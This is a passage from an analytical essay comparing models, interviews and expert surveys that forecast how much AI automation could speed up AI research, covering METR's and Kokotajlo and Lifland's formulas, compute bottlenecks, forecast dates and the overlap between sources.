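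The modellers answer that if code took no effort to write, a lab could reorganise its experiments, for example by giving all its chips to one team at a time, and so reduce the waiting time, which the formula treats as constant. Some of Forethought's interviewees would object that labs already use their chips carefully. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves warn that time spent thinking and planning might become the bottleneck sooner than they expect, though they also left out any help the AI would give with choosing experiments.

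A lab could test part of this disagreement by measuring how much faster a team works with five times its usual chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that going from a fifth of a company's chips to all of them would make a team only about 1.5 times as fast, but that the same increase would make it nearly 5 times as fast if coding took no time. If they are right, the speedup from extra chips should have grown steadily since 2024 as agents took over the coding. No lab has published such a comparison.

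METR's simpler model gives automated coding much less credit. It uses the same 1/(1 − *a*) for labour, and assumes that AI could do 25 to 50 per cent of the work in January 2026, which made labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. But research also needs compute, so the model raises this gain to a power that Kwa's assumptions put between about 0.10 and 0.35. If AI did 60 per cent of the work, research output would then rise by only 9 to 38 per cent. Even at the top of the range, output would be five times as high only if AI did 99 per cent of the work:

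(1 / (1 − 0.99))^0.35 = 5

No researcher in any of the interviews described a job that was 99 per cent coding. However, the formula's exponent of 0.35 may be too low. METR later estimated that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the formula, AI would have to do 78 per cent of the work to produce that speedup, but Claude led only 26 per cent of it in August 2026. Although Claude also assisted with much of the rest, the gap is large enough to suggest that either the formula understates AI's benefit or METR's estimate is too high.

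Owen warns that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than the hours saved. For example, a commenter on Kwa's analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers considered a case where half of the time goes to work other than coding, and code is useful only in fixed proportion to that work. Useful output could then at most double, however fast coding became. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so either much of the extra code adds little, or code can partly replace other work.

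The first explanation supports the researchers who expected modest gains, and the second supports Kokotajlo and Lifland. METR (2026) gives an example of the first, in which a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display that would otherwise have taken far longer but isn't very important to the project. In its survey of technical workers, METR therefore tried to measure how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work. An example of the second would be a lab that has agents write many small experiments to replace one large one.

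Paleka makes the best case for large gains from execution alone. A lab can easily produce training examples, if necessary by recording its own staff, for the tasks that fill a researcher's day, such as turning instructions into code, watching runs and spotting anomalies in data. Automating these tasks lets a researcher see the result of an idea sooner and try the next one. An AI that is bad at independent research could therefore still speed up a lab considerably, and tests of such research would not detect the change. Owen's pessimists thought this work too routine to matter much, but they were considering the time saved on tasks, not how many more ideas a person could try.

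### When AI does all the research

Forethought's interviewees expected AI progress as a whole to be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast in a company where AI did everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate only software progress, which they put at 25 times as fast with their superhuman researcher. Both scenarios have 30 times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, but the interviewees imagined copies of existing employees, whereas every AI researcher in Kokotajlo and Lifland's model is as good as the best human.

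The second difference needs a conversion. If half of current progress comes from compute that keeps growing at its usual rate, then an overall speed-up of *k* requires software to improve 2*k* − 1 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the answers instead, which gives similar results except when *k* is small. The table also applies their factor of 2.5 for having only top researchers.

| Interviewee's answer | Software progress alone | With every researcher as good as the best |
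|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lowest) | 2 | 5 |
| 5 (average) | 9 | 22.5 |
| 20 (highest) | 39 | 97.5 |

The average answer is close to the model's speed-up of 25, which is expected because the modellers used that average as an input. The lowest answer implies that automating all of research with the best possible staff would speed it up about as much as automating only the coding does in the model. The highest answer implies a speed-up almost four times the model's. The model's value is well inside the range of the interviews, but that range is wide enough to fit almost any view except that automation would have no effect.

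Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI labs are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers. If this were strictly true, even unlimited labour would not speed up research. None of Forethought's interviewees went that far, although most named experiments as the main limit. METR's simpler model raises labour to a power between 0.10 and 0.35, so 900 times the labour would make software research between 1.9 and 11 times as fast. This covers the lower part of the interviewees' range.

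AI workers would also need chips that a lab could otherwise use for experiments. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants gave limited compute as a reason for labs to keep their best research models for themselves. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Forethought avoided the problem by assuming extra chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that 5 per cent of a company's compute in 2027 could run 200,000 copies of an AI, which would match the output of 50,000 workers at 30 times human speed.

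This assumption matters much less than the disagreement about what the AI workers would achieve. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a lab with a tenth of its compute would go 40 per cent as fast. By the same rule, a lab that gave up half of its chips to run AI workers would still go about 76 per cent as fast (0.4^0.3).

The largest speed-ups in the models come later, from AI that is better at research than any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 250-fold speed-up from a superintelligent researcher and a 2,000-fold speed-up from general superintelligence. Nobody asked Forethought's interviewees about such an AI, so there are no answers to compare with these estimates. A sceptical reply, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, lists four improvements that a 2,500-fold speed-up might require, and calls any one of them a remarkable achievement. The AI could choose experiments ten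 times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half the experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute.

The highest figures any of Forethought's interviewees gave for removing bugs, better design and smaller experiments were 5, 5 and 10. These come from different people and multiply to 250, a tenth of what the sceptic's list requires. One interviewee thought that better allocation of staff and chips could add a further factor of 10 to 100, which would make up the difference, but still expected overall AI progress to be only 20 times as fast. The modellers can fairly answer that these gains were for copies of ordinary employees and that a far more capable AI might find savings no employee would think of, though the figure of 2,000 then depends on an ability nobody has observed. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that their forecast relies heavily on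 intuition, and argue that any forecast of this period has to, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### When it might happen

The forecasts in the table are for different milestones and come from different years, so some of the distance between them is not disagreement.

| Forecast made in | Who or what made it | What AI would do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Impacts' respondents | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
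| 2023 | AI Impacts' respondents | The whole job of an AI researcher | Between 2050 and 2116 |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | Human-level AI | 2040 |
| 2024 | The two most optimistic of Owen's eight interviewees | Write and run experiments from a description | By 2029 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's model | The whole job of the best AI researcher | July 2027, if AI can do all the coding by March 2027 |
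| February 2026 | METR's simpler model | More than 99 per cent of AI research | 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo, for AI Futures Project | All the coding at a leading AI company | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | 5 of 18 Anthropic staff | The job of an entry-level researcher | Already, or at least even odds after three more months' work on scaffolding |
| April and May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Nearly all non-physical professional work | Between 2050 and 2065 |

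In 2023, the questionnaire and the model gave fairly close dates. Owen gives an even earlier date from the questionnaire, reporting that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task, including AI research, by 2044. He adds that the forecasts are not robust, because other wordings of the question gave different results. The gap of four to seven years between 2040 and the questionnaire's dates is small compared with the effects of wording.

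By 2026 the gap was much larger, with the expert panel's central date around two decades later than the date from METR's model. Part of the difference is because the panel's milestone covers many professions besides AI research. The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about slowdowns. AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it, whereas the panel's forecasts include every possible cause of delay.

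Kwa, in METR's note, thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. A panellist who agrees might give the panel's milestone a 90 per cent chance by 2050 if neither happens. The panel's answers imply an overall chance of 40 per cent. To also hold that overall forecast, the panellist could give at most a 44 per cent chance (0.4/0.9) that AI avoids both obstacles. So the median panellist either considers an obstacle more likely than not or rejects Kwa's conclusion. The panel's published forecasts don't show which.

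The models' dates are not very stable either. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 in all its forecasts, but a revision a month later made the dates noticeably later. The December 2025 model put the same milestone in late 2031, but within months its builders were moving their dates earlier. AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and that at 75 per cent of the predicted pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead thought his own version of the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

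So far, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but faster than the questionnaire respondents and the panel expected on most of the coding and mathematics that can now be checked. The models' forecasts were closer, but they differ most from the panel's on the months after AI automates research, which has not happened yet.

### Estimating the parts and the whole

Researchers know their own tasks better than any modeller, but they find it hard to combine their estimates of separate gains into an overall figure. One of Forethought's interviewees expected each of four technical improvements (lower-precision arithmetic and changes to architecture, data and optimisers) to bring a twofold gain. These gains would multiply to 16, but the interviewee expected AI progress to go only 3.3 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the same pattern across the group. The interviewees'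 estimates for separate gains multiply to an average of 14, while their direct estimates of the overall gain average 5.

The modellers had the same difficulty. Multiplying the gains on their own list gave 417, but they settled on 25. The lower numbers are probably better in both cases because the gains overlap, but nobody knows how much the overlap should reduce the total. A model built from individual gains needs a rule for combining them.

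Modellers have better information about overall trends, such as growth in training compute and software efficiency, but know less about the research work. Kwa describes the numbers in METR's simpler model as educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. He proposes asking lab employees how much AI speeds them up, running more randomised trials and listing what gets automated each year. Inference Magazine similarly complains that most economics work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI lab.

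How to resolve a mismatch between researchers and a model therefore depends on the assumption. If researchers say that debugging takes most of their coding time and a model implies that it takes very little, the model should change. If researchers expect efficiency to stop improving after years of steady growth, the trend deserves more weight than their impression. Neither researchers nor modellers have experienced the speed-up from automated coding, which depends on how a lab would reorganise itself once coding was automated. Research managers who have already had to reorganise in this way could probably estimate it better.

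### Shared people and shared sources

Some of the same people worked on both the interviews and the models. Tom Davidson co-wrote Forethought's interview study, built the 2023 model, and co-wrote the 2025 model with Houlden. Eli Lifland commented on a draft of Forethought's study, then used its results in the AI 2027 forecast. METR's model is a simplified version of AI Futures Project's model, so their similar conclusions are not independent.

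The agreement about order is not independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers to Owen's study for a more detailed picture of the research process. A few months after they divided research into "experiment selection" and "experiment implementation", a forecasting researcher used the same two terms in an interview with Field and colleagues. This researcher, one of the 15 who distinguished ideation from execution, had probably read the forecast or talked to people who had. AI Futures Project estimates how fast AI's help with coding is growing partly from Anthropic's polls, so the dates it forecasts will resemble the views of lab staff even if both are wrong.

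A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors in *n* people's answers have a correlation of *c* with one another, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent answers. Forethought's five interviewees all came from the interviewers' own networks. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the five would be worth 1.7.

The evidence is still useful despite the overlap. Before asking their friends at the labs how much faster a company of top researchers would go, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor of 4. The friends' median was 6.25, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used that number instead of their own. Few people do AI research at the frontier, and anyone who wants to learn how it works has to ask them. A model built without their answers would be more independent but probably worse.

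AI Impacts' respondents have the fewest connections to the modellers of any group, and their dates are the furthest from the models' dates. They still agree with the interviewees about the importance of compute. Some of them may have misread the question, but they can't have got their answer from Forethought's interviews, which didn't begin until the following year.
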